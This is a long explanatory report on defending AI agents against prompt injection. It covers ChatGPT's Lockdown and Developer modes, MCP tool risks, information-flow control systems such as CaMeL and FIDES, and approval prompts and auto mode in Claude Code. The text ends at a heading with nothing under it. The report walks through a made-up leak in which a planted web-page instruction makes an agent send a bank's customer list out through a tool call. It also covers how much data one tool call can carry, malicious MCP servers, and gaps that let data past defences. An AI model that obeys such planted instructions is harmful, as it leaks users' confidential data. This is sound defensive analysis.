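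Lockdown Mode also doesn't stop prompt injections from reaching the model. OpenAI warns that one could arrive in a stored web page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. If someone uploads three suppliers' bids and asks which is best, a hidden sentence in one of them might bias the recommendation. No data would leave, but the user might choose the wrong supplier.

### What Developer Mode adds

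Before Developer Mode launched, ChatGPT's connections to outside tools mainly read or fetched data (InfoQ, 2025). The new mode lets a user connect any remote MCP server, a program that offers the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of inputs. When the model uses a tool, ChatGPT sends the inputs to the server, which runs the tool and returns a result. A company could offer one tool that searches its customer records and another that updates them.

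ChatGPT asks for confirmation before write actions by default. It identifies them by a label that the tool's developer supplies, and it treats any tool without a read-only label as one that writes. This protects users when an honest developer forgets the label, but a dishonest developer can label a harmful tool as read-only.

Custom servers can also supply untrusted content, since the model reads their tool descriptions and results. A malicious server can therefore provide both the planted instruction and a way to send data out. The only other part of the trifecta it needs is private information in the chat. OpenAI tells users to watch for servers that try to steal information. When OpenAI launched Developer Mode in September 2025, Willison called it dangerous on Hacker News and doubted that people would pay much attention to its many warnings.

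### One leak, step by step

Suppose a developer at a bank uploads its confidential customer list and asks ChatGPT which business customers have changed their names. ChatGPT consults a stored web page about company names. It also has a custom tool that looks up companies by visiting whatever web address the model supplies. An attacker planted an instruction in the page before OpenAI stored it, telling the model to send the customer list to the attacker's site in its next lookup.

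The step "upload" puts the customer list in the chat, which leads to the state Loaded. The step "read page" then adds the planted instruction, which leads to Steered. From there, "call tool" leads to Leaked, the forbidden state, in which the attacker has the list.

| Steps available | Furthest state | Does the attacker get the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Loaded | No |
| Upload, read page | Steered | No, but the answer may be wrong |
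| Upload, call tool | Loaded | No, provided that the tool and its server are honest |
| Upload, read page, call tool | Leaked | Yes, if the model follows the planted instruction |

Lockdown Mode keeps "upload" and "read page", so a user in that mode can still reach the Steered state. The list stays private only because the last step, sending data out, is missing. Any custom tool that accepts free text could restore that step. Even a tool that only looks things up could do so, because the model chooses the words in the lookup and a planted instruction can influence that choice.

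The conflict therefore extends to tools that only read data. According to OpenAI's help page on custom servers, individual Pro subscribers can use only tools that read or fetch data, although the Developer Mode page lists Pro and Plus accounts as eligible for the full mode. A read-only limit stops a tool from deleting the customer records, but a search can still send them out. If OpenAI blocked every call to a custom server, users could add tools and read their descriptions but not use them.

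### How much a lookup can carry

The amount of data that can leave in one call depends on the inputs the tool accepts. If a tool accepts n different inputs, one call can carry at most log₂ n bits, ignoring any information in its timing. OpenAI's *Quickstart* uses the example of a dice-rolling tool. If such a tool accepts no input, a call reveals little more to the server than that someone requested a roll.

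If the model has to pick one of 16 sales regions when it calls a tool, each call can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A ten-digit account number has 10¹⁰ possible values, or about 33.2 bits, so leaking one would take at least nine calls. A search box that accepts 1,000 characters could carry 33 customers' details in a single call, at 30 characters per customer.

A designer could therefore let users keep some custom tools in a hardened mode by restricting inputs to short menus and limiting the number of calls. This would work for checking a regional sales total, but not for searching a database or filing a bug report, which need free text and are typical of the tools people connect. Designs that restrict where private data may go, instead of how much a tool accepts, can preserve more of these uses.

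### Fixed limits and the model's judgement

Lockdown Mode uses what OpenAI calls deterministic limits, which apply whatever the model has read or decided. When OpenAI can't give strong deterministic guarantees for a feature, it turns the feature off. OpenAI could instead have asked a model to judge each call and block only the dangerous ones. Willison praises the choice of deterministic limits because a sufficiently devious attack can subvert that model too.

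ChatGPT uses safety checks outside Lockdown Mode, and they can be hard to predict. In *Intermittent ChatGPT MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reports that ChatGPT sometimes blocked harmless calls before they reached the developer's server, although the same calls later succeeded. This is one person's experience, and the developer inferred the cause from the error message. But if the checks do vary in this way, they are unreliable both for a developer who needs harmless calls to go through and for a bank that needs harmful ones stopped.

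A low success rate per attempt also gives limited protection, because attackers can try repeatedly. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that strong prompt injections against its Claude Opus 4.5 model succeeded about 5% of the time on the first attempt and about a third of the time within ten attempts. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so these figures are a poor guide to the current risk.

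Even a much lower rate would leave a problem. Suppose a planted instruction works only once in 1,000 attempts, and an attacker gets it in front of assistants 1,000 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

That might be acceptable if a successful attack leaked only a shopping list, but a bank with a confidential customer database has more reason to want a limit that doesn't depend on the model resisting every attempt.

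Fixed limits have drawbacks too. They block harmless weather lookups along with data theft, and they work only if engineers have found every route by which data can leave. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that Check Point researchers had found a route that Lockdown Mode left open, which OpenAI then patched. Such a mistake is serious, but engineers can usually close a known route completely. It is much harder to show that a model will resist every possible wording of an attack.

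### What this implies about ChatGPT's default settings

Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode, but he concluded that if ChatGPT needs it to block determined attempts to steal data, its default settings don't provide robust protection against them.

OpenAI acknowledges that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. It marks a short list of these features with an "Elevated Risk" label in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser, usually with an explanation of the risk. Developer Mode also has the label. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the standard warranties for its generally available services don't cover labelled features, so people who turn them on accept some legal risk as well as the technical risk. OpenAI plans to remove a label once its safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use.

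We can't tell from the weakness of the default settings how often attackers exploit it. Even without Lockdown Mode, OpenAI uses sandboxes, monitoring and protections against hiding data in web addresses. The Decoder reported in June that OpenAI's help page described prompt injection as "not currently a major risk", though one that could grow. By the end of October, OpenAI had replaced that answer with a statement that prompt injection is a known risk when an AI system processes untrusted content. Neither answer includes figures for real thefts, so it is hard for ordinary users to judge whether Lockdown Mode is worth the inconvenience.

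Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, argued that losing features is worthwhile for people who are at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. People like the developer at the bank are at risk because of the data they handle.

### Trusted tools in company workspaces

Some organizations may still be able to combine Lockdown Mode with custom tools safely, despite the leak in the example. In managed workspaces, such as those on OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu plans, administrators can keep apps, including custom MCP tools, running in Lockdown Mode and can allow only some of an app's actions.

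Whether a tool breaks the guarantee depends on who can see what the tool receives. Suppose the bank runs its own MCP server, which only searches the bank's customer database. If a planted instruction makes the model put the whole customer list into a search, the list leaves OpenAI's network but goes to a computer that already holds it, so the attacker doesn't get it. Any such tool conflicts with a guarantee that no data leaves OpenAI's network, but if the guarantee is that no attacker gets the data, the only tools that conflict with it are those that could pass data to an attacker.

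For the same reason, OpenAI advises administrators against allowing any action in an untrusted app. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk of leaking data directly, although the data it brings into the chat could leave by another route. Writing to a trusted app is suitable only if the administrator is confident that nobody untrusted can see the effects. For instance, the bank might let ChatGPT add notes to a private support ticket but not comment on a public bug report, where an attacker could read what it wrote.

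Tools can also change after an administrator has approved them, much like the browser extension that the Karma group hijacked. OpenAI partly addresses this by keeping a frozen copy of each approved server's list of tools and inputs. If the server's developer adds a tool, it doesn't become available until an administrator reviews and publishes the change. But the server runs elsewhere, so administrators still have to trust its operator, who could start copying every search to a third party without changing the list.

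Lockdown Mode also changes how permissions combine. Normally, an employee has a permission if any of their roles grants it, even if another role denies it. According to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, restrictions from a Lockdown Mode role apply even when an ordinary role grants the feature. Adding someone to a project group therefore can't accidentally restore a feature that could let data out, but someone who needs a tool that the Lockdown role blocks may have to ask a workspace owner to remove them from the role.

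An earlier design, sync connectors, avoided some live calls by copying a company's files to OpenAI in advance. ChatGPT could then search the copy without sending a request to the outside service. Help Net Security reported in June that OpenAI considered these connectors less risky in Lockdown Mode for that reason. Stored web pages are safer than live ones for the same reason. Stored copies can't support tools that need current data or make changes, but they suit an employee who only wants to search last year's contracts.

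In October, however, OpenAI retired administrator-managed connectors and told companies to use live apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams instead, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. The change may matter little for security in these cases, because the requests go to companies that already store the files. OpenAI's advice on Lockdown Mode still mentions indexed sources, so some form of the older design may remain.

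### Individuals with their own tools

A self-employed developer could run an MCP server as private as the bank's, and OpenAI offers a way to connect it to ChatGPT without exposing it to the public internet. But OpenAI doesn't describe any way for the owner of a personal account to exempt a trusted server from Lockdown Mode's limits. For that developer, the conflict appears to be OpenAI's choice, since the company has built the necessary control but gives it to administrators.

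OpenAI has a plausible reason to hesitate. To choose a safe server, a person needs to know who runs it, what it does with its inputs and who else can see the results. Someone who connects a server because an online tutorial recommended it may know none of this. Administrators can make the same mistake, but they are more likely to have security staff to ask.

Individuals can turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat instead. This would suit someone who wants to plan a holiday with live search and has nothing confidential in that chat. It doesn't help with the customer list, because it removes all of the mode's protection from the chat that uses the list.

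An exception for one chat may also put information from other chats at risk. Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, which can carry details from one chat into another. If ChatGPT remembers a customer's name from a protected chat, an unprotected chat with live browsing might have access to it. In principle, a planted instruction could also pass between chats this way. Someone who relies on these exceptions would be safer with memory turned off, but would have to repeat background information in each chat.

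### Whether the two modes still exclude each other

In June 2026, OpenAI's help page for Lockdown Mode still said that turning on either mode turned the other off. That sentence has since disappeared, while OpenAI has changed how people connect custom servers:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's instructions |
|---|---|
| June | Turning on either mode turns the other off |
| 19 August | Turn on Developer Mode before connecting a server |
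| 24 September | Developer Mode is still necessary for creating apps from custom servers |
| 31 October | The Lockdown Mode page no longer mentions Developer Mode |
| 22 November | Users can add a server without Developer Mode if they accept a risk warning |
| 3 December | The Lockdown Mode page still doesn't mention Developer Mode |

The dates on OpenAI's Lockdown Mode and custom server pages suggest that it revised both around 27 October. OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin* describes the same new procedure, with a warning for each server and no separate mode to turn on. But the *ChatGPT release notes* list no change to either mode between 21 September and 30 October.

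The missing sentence could mean that OpenAI now lets people turn on both modes. OpenAI could also have removed it because custom servers no longer depend on Developer Mode, or just to shorten the page. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained the change, so it's unclear whether the two modes still exclude each other.

For users, it matters more whether a custom tool can receive a call while Lockdown Mode is on. In managed workspaces it can, if the administrator allows it. On personal accounts, the limits on live access to outside services probably still block most such calls, however the switches behave. A user could test this by turning on Lockdown Mode, connecting a harmless server and checking whether it logs a request. If it does, data could leave through that tool, and it would be unwise to upload anything confidential to the same chat.

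## Letting an AI agent keep its tools by controlling where data may go

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode prevents data theft mainly by removing tools that could send data out. Another approach leaves the tools in place and tracks the data. The system records where each piece of information came from and who may see it, and checks every tool call against a rule before making it. The bank developer's assistant could then look up a company's address with an outside search tool, but couldn't pass that tool the confidential customer list. Computer scientists call this approach information-flow control and have studied it since the 1970s.

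### One email task in CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies the idea to AI agents. It splits the work between two language models, as Willison had suggested in 2023. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that calls tools. It never receives emails, web pages or other material that an attacker might have written. A quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the planning model's program and makes the tool calls.

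Suppose the developer asks the assistant to find the auditor's address in a colleague's latest email and send the auditor the customer list. The planning model writes a program with four steps:

| Step in the plan | What carries it out | What planted text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the colleague's latest email | Interpreter | Nothing |
| Find the auditor's address in it | Quarantined model | The address |
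| Open the customer list | Interpreter | Nothing |
| Send the list to the address | Interpreter, if the rules allow it | Where the list would go |

If the email contains an instruction to delete the bank's files, the planning model never reads it and the quarantined model can't act on it. A plan may include alternatives, such as asking the user for an address if the email doesn't contain one, and the email can then affect which alternative the interpreter follows. But the email can't add steps to the plan, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains.

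A false address would be a more effective attack. The quarantined model might return it, and the interpreter would then follow the original plan and send the list to the attacker. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*. The customer list's label might allow bank staff and the auditor to read it. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the recipient against that label and blocks the email because the attacker isn't on it. If somebody forgot to put the auditor on the label, the same check would block the legitimate email too.

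A text that draws on several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. If the permitted readers of two documents are R₁ and R₂, only people in R₁ ∩ R₂ may read a text based on both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that deals with Alex's unanswered emails. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to know the figures yet. After reading both, the agent may write only to {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply on its own. The rule prevents a leak here even though nobody has attacked the agent.

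### Task success and attacks on AgentDojo

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office suite, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. It plants instructions in the material the agent reads and counts how often the agent carries them out.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL originally eliminated nearly all attacks while keeping comparable task performance. Later tests also found that it stops attacks, but with a much larger loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system, which calls tools step by step in the usual way, completed 59 tasks and had a low rate of successful attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's rules halved its success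 on the banking tasks. Both teams were presenting rival systems, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to the test, so these results may be unfair to CaMeL. The loss also depends on how strict the rules are and which model writes the plans.

Removing tools can be just as damaging. *The Same Zero* (2026) tests a defence that, before the agent starts, removes the tools a task doesn't seem to need. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it stopped the attacks in all 576 runs, but task success fell from 86.6% with no defence to 25.0%.

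*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and shows the planning model only a name for it, such as "email_1". The model can pass email_1 to another tool or have a quarantined model summarise it. It can also open the text, but FIDES then treats its later decisions as possibly influenced by an attacker, and the rules block actions such as payments.

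The table shows the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when not under attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in a separate test. The attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
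| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, task success was about 84% with no rules, 42% when the ordinary agent had to obey them, and 50% with FIDES. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew from 8 points to 16. Both models are now old, so current agents would probably lose less task success under the rules.

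### Which tasks fail, and what the protection costs to run

Costa and colleagues examined the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o and found that the rules had usually worked as intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Once the agent has read the file, the rules block the payment because an attacker might have written the instructions. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks, the agent has to read data to determine what to do. The remaining failures were the model's mistakes, such as confusing the names of stored values or fetching untrusted data it didn't need.

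FIDES has a partial remedy, which the AgentDojo test left out. The quarantined model can be limited to answering a question with "yes" or "no", or with a choice from a short list. To find out whether an email asks for a meeting, the planning model needs only one bit, which is too little to carry an attacker's instructions. A second request to the quarantined model extracts the date and the names, and the agent creates the calendar entry without the planning model reading the email. An attacker could still cause a false appointment, but couldn't turn the task into a bank transfer.

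Running two models also costs more. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on the median AgentDojo task CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. CaMeL is also much slower than simpler defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026), partly because its plans are longer than ordinary tool calls.

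Plans become even longer when an agent operates a whole computer, because the planning model must plan for anything that might appear on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), 17 such tasks cost $5.40, or about 32 cents each, and one more safety check raised the total to $11.57. This expense would hardly matter to a bank, but it might to someone who runs thousands of small tasks a day.

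### What the systems of 2026 improve

Zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is weaker evidence than it looks, because recent models resist many of its attacks without a defense. In *The Same Zero*, only 4.3% of the attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. A test that assumes the model fails is more informative. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested SPIDES, a successor to FIDES for web-browsing agents, by letting the attacker choose the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. No attack succeeded, and SPIDES still completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

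SPIDES gets its labels from website operators, who mark which parts of a page are their own, which come from strangers and which are confidential. On a shop's product page, for instance, the price would be trusted, a customer's review untrusted and the saved card number private. This worked in a test on 28 purpose-built websites. On the real web, operators would have to add these labels, and the user would have to decide which operators to trust.

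Garby and colleagues worked on gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program starts with a public note that reads "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if the user's bank balance is below a certain amount. CaMeL marks the note as secret only if the program changes it. If the balance is high, the note stays public, and anyone who reads it learns something about the balance. CaMeL also retries a plan after a rule blocks it, and a plan designed to leak data could use each blocked attempt to reveal one more bit.

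An alternative is an agent called Randori, written in a small programming language that labels every value, with a computer-checked proof that the tracking is sound. On the banking tasks, Randori did about as well as CaMeL did with its rules off, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures involved plans that explicitly marked untrusted data as trustworthy. For example, one AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay whatever a file says, and the attack replaces the file's contents. The agent can't determine from an "untrusted" label whether the file's payment request is the one the user meant.

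CaMeL checks its rules only when it reaches each tool call, so it may carry out many steps before reaching a final one that is forbidden. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before running any of it. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, and the plan leaves out the approval, CaMeLoT detects the omission and has the planning model repair the plan. It simplifies loops to make this check possible, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

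People who connect several agents have a further problem, because CaMeL's protection can be lost when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL in each of three agents: one coordinated the work, one searched a database and one sent messages. They asked the agents to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents kept the instruction away from their planning models. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

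Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Since CaMeL in each agent already reduced the rate to 0.2%, the benchmark's attacks seem to rarely exploit this gap, but an attacker who knows about the gap could design one that does.

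### Tools that describe themselves

An outsider can't easily influence the plan in CaMeL or FIDES, because the planning model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions. Those descriptions are the weak point for people who add their own tools. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, but a custom MCP server supplies its own. A malicious description therefore goes directly to the planning model, which is supposed to read nothing from an attacker.

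The rules also depend on knowing what each tool does. Besides the read-only label that ChatGPT's Developer Mode relies on, MCP has optional labels for other properties, such as whether a tool deals only with a closed set of systems. All of these labels are hints, which software should distrust unless it trusts the server that provides them (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Honest developers often provide no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers. Every server in the sample labelled either all of its tools or none. By default, MCP treats an unlabelled tool as the worst case.

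Microsoft made the opposite choice when it added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that the experimental feature treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer adds a web-search tool and forgets the label, FIDES treats text from a hostile page as trusted. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default, which makes tools easy to add but can leave developers without the protection and unaware that they have lost it.

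Microsoft also offers a gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers, but for each tool, somebody has to specify the form of its results, write a function that works out their labels, and write or choose a rule. The median server in the random sample had eight tools, so a typical server would need 24 of these items. As a shortcut, Microsoft suggests using MCP's own labels and allowing all calls to tools that their servers label read-only and closed to the outside. That is reasonable for a company's own servers, but a malicious server could apply both labels falsely.

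The available descriptions are not much help with this work. Of the 10,831 servers in *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), 3,449 gave wrong meanings for some inputs and 3,093 lacked descriptions of what their tools return. Missing return descriptions are a particular problem for CaMeL, which has to write its plan before it has any results. Small errors in the rules also matter. *The Same Zero* describes a security check that looked for recipients in input fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", but AgentDojo's email tool calls its fields "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

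### Malicious servers and add-ons

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial MCP server for sending email, was secretly copying every message to an outside address. People were downloading it about 1,500 times a week. Earlier versions had worked properly, and a single added line introduced the copying.

A second, larger case came in early 2026, when Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons, known as skills, in the public marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Many came with instructions to install another program first, and that program stole passwords.

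Careless servers appear to be much more common than malicious ones in ordinary MCP registries. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified 377 servers with vulnerabilities in one registry, but only 6 suspicious tool descriptions. One of these included an instruction for the model to finish its task and then call another tool, which marked an email as handled. An automatic scan can miss well-hidden malicious instructions, so 6 is a minimum. An attacker who takes over a vulnerable server gets whatever access its users have given it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 known vulnerabilities across 45 servers.

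### Review, signatures, registries and outside enforcement

If a vendor reviewed every tool before users connected it, the mode would no longer be extensible. OpenAI doesn't vet or certify custom MCP apps, according to its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), although it blocks known malicious domains and screens tool calls. It advises organisations to treat any data they send to a custom server as shared externally.

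Digital signatures solve a narrower problem. They show who published a program and that nobody has altered it since, so they would stop a thief from substituting a different program. But the harmful version of postmark-mcp came from the package's own developer, who could have signed it like any other version.

A registry that inspects code can do more. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) presents a tool that checks whether a server's descriptions match what its code does, and notes that mismatches may come from outdated documentation. A registry that ran such a check on every new version might have caught the line added to postmark-mcp. The check offers less assurance about a server that runs on someone else's computer, where the user still has to trust the operator.

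*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) presents another defence, Tool-Guard, which isolates part of the agent's planning from malicious tool descriptions. It uses about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Tool-Guard protects the plan, but it can't reveal what a tool does with the data it receives.

The MCP maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data. These don't depend on the tool being trustworthy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that prototypes can already enforce rules on existing agents without modifying them. It also finds that most such systems are better at controlling actions than at keeping data confidential. In *A2M* (2026), rules modelled on FIDES cut the success rates of three kinds of attack by hostile MCP tools to between 11% and 23%.

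Even strict network controls have a limit, as postmark-mcp shows. An email server has to receive private messages and contact an email provider, so a firewall that let it contact only that provider would still have let it add a recipient. The user would have needed either a server from someone trustworthy or a check on the final message after it left the tool.

### Which tools can stay

The conflict is easiest to resolve for tools whose operators may already see the data, such as the bank's own customer search. Controlling where data may go means that somebody has to write labels and rules, some tasks will fail, and the agent may use about three times as many tokens. These drawbacks are shrinking as models improve.

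The agent can also keep a tool written by a stranger, but with less access. It doesn't have to rely on the tool's description if it treats everything it sends to the tool as public and everything it gets back as untrusted. It should also keep the description away from the planning model, perhaps by having the user write a short replacement. The developer could then use a stranger's currency converter while the customer list is open, provided that nothing from the list influences the inputs. But sending the list itself to a stranger's server conflicts with keeping it from strangers, however good the labels are.

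That reasoning holds only if the tool gets data only from the agent. Many MCP servers run on the user's computer, where they can often read files directly, so they need a sandbox as well. A server that holds the user's password or access token for another service can misuse that account even when the agent hasn't called the server.

General-purpose tools are harder to accommodate. Zverev and colleagues note that one browser command, "click", may follow a link or delete an account, depending on the page. A tool that runs any command the agent writes is even less predictable. A rule can allow such tools only in situations where every possible effect is acceptable, so a cautious rule will block much of what power users want them for. A sandbox around the whole task would allow more, provided it contains only data the user is willing to lose.

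The unavoidable part of the conflict is over who decides what the agent does. A design that guarantees untrusted text never chooses an important action can't also let the agent follow whatever instructions it finds in a stranger's file. When the user knows the possible actions in advance, FIDES can keep some of that usefulness by offering a few approved choices.

For most individuals, the main obstacle is that the work is still unfinished. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental version of these protections with built-in rules for some of GitHub's own tools. Microsoft says the experimental version doesn't yet support other MCP servers, which power users would want to add.

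## Approval prompts in coding agents: why asking each time does not replace a mode

Tracking where data may go is still experimental in coding agents. Most rely on a simpler protection, the approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before it happens. Prompts could in principle replace a separate hardened mode, because the agent can attempt anything and the user can refuse whatever looks dangerous. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a good test of this idea because Anthropic has published data on how people answer its prompts, and in August 2026 it began replacing them by default with an automatic check.

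### Claude Code's choices

Claude Code runs on the developer's own computer, where it can edit files and run shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything the developer can. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, it launched with the simplest possible defence. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users now have four main choices:

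| Choice | What decides | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | The user, one action at a time | Read files |
| Auto mode | Fixed rules and a second AI model, the classifier | Anything the rules or the classifier allow |
| Bypassing permissions | Nothing, apart from a few exceptions | Almost anything |
| Sandbox | Limits that the operating system enforces | Run shell commands within those limits |

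Anthropic calls manual mode, auto mode and bypassing permissions "permission modes". Its *Choose a permission mode* lists three more, including one in which Claude has to present a plan before it edits anything. A permission mode determines whether an action runs, while the sandbox limits what a running command can reach, so developers can use both.

Bypassing permissions comes closest to an extensible mode, since the agent can write and run any program without anyone reviewing it. Anthropic's *permission modes* recommends doing this only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine. Claude Code still normally asks before deleting something like the user's whole home directory, but developers can turn off that prompt too with the `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` setting.

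Auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in it from 14 August. Current versions of Claude Code use it by default on all plans for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

Suppose the developer at the bank asks Claude to fix a failing test. In auto mode, Claude can read the code and edit most files in the project folder without review. If it tries to upload a log file to another company's website, the upload needs the classifier's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Claude's explanations therefore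 can't sway the decision, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly.

The classifier runs a fast first check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to approval prompts.

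### Approval fatigue

Within weeks of launching Claude Code, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Users approved about 93% of prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in figures it published in August 2026.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 99.9% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they push back when they are paying attention. This comparison is weak because rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes. A developer might reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong database.

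Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed, and 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Independent research also suggests that people often approve actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action this way. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Reviewing the code does not replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

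Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of the developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.

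Even an attentive user can't judge a request if the prompt leaves out what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a script, for example, may show the script's name but not what the script will do to the user's files.

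### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For a coding study comparing people with auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

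People blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Subtraction gives 137 commands that both blocked (143 − 6) and 110 that neither blocked (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
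| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People and auto mode disagreed about 806 commands, and auto mode was right about 800 of them, which is far too lopsided to be chance. Requiring human approval as well as auto mode's for every command would have increased the number blocked by only six, to 943, or 89.6%.

People did particularly badly on the commands that auto mode allowed, blocking 6 of 116, or 5.2%. If their successes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have blocked about 16. Some dangerous commands are probably hard for both people and classifiers to detect, which makes a person a poor backup for the classifier.

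People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions grew longer, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but part of it may be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue also can't fully explain why people approved dangerous commands, since they approved about five in six even early in a session.

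### How far the result applies outside the study

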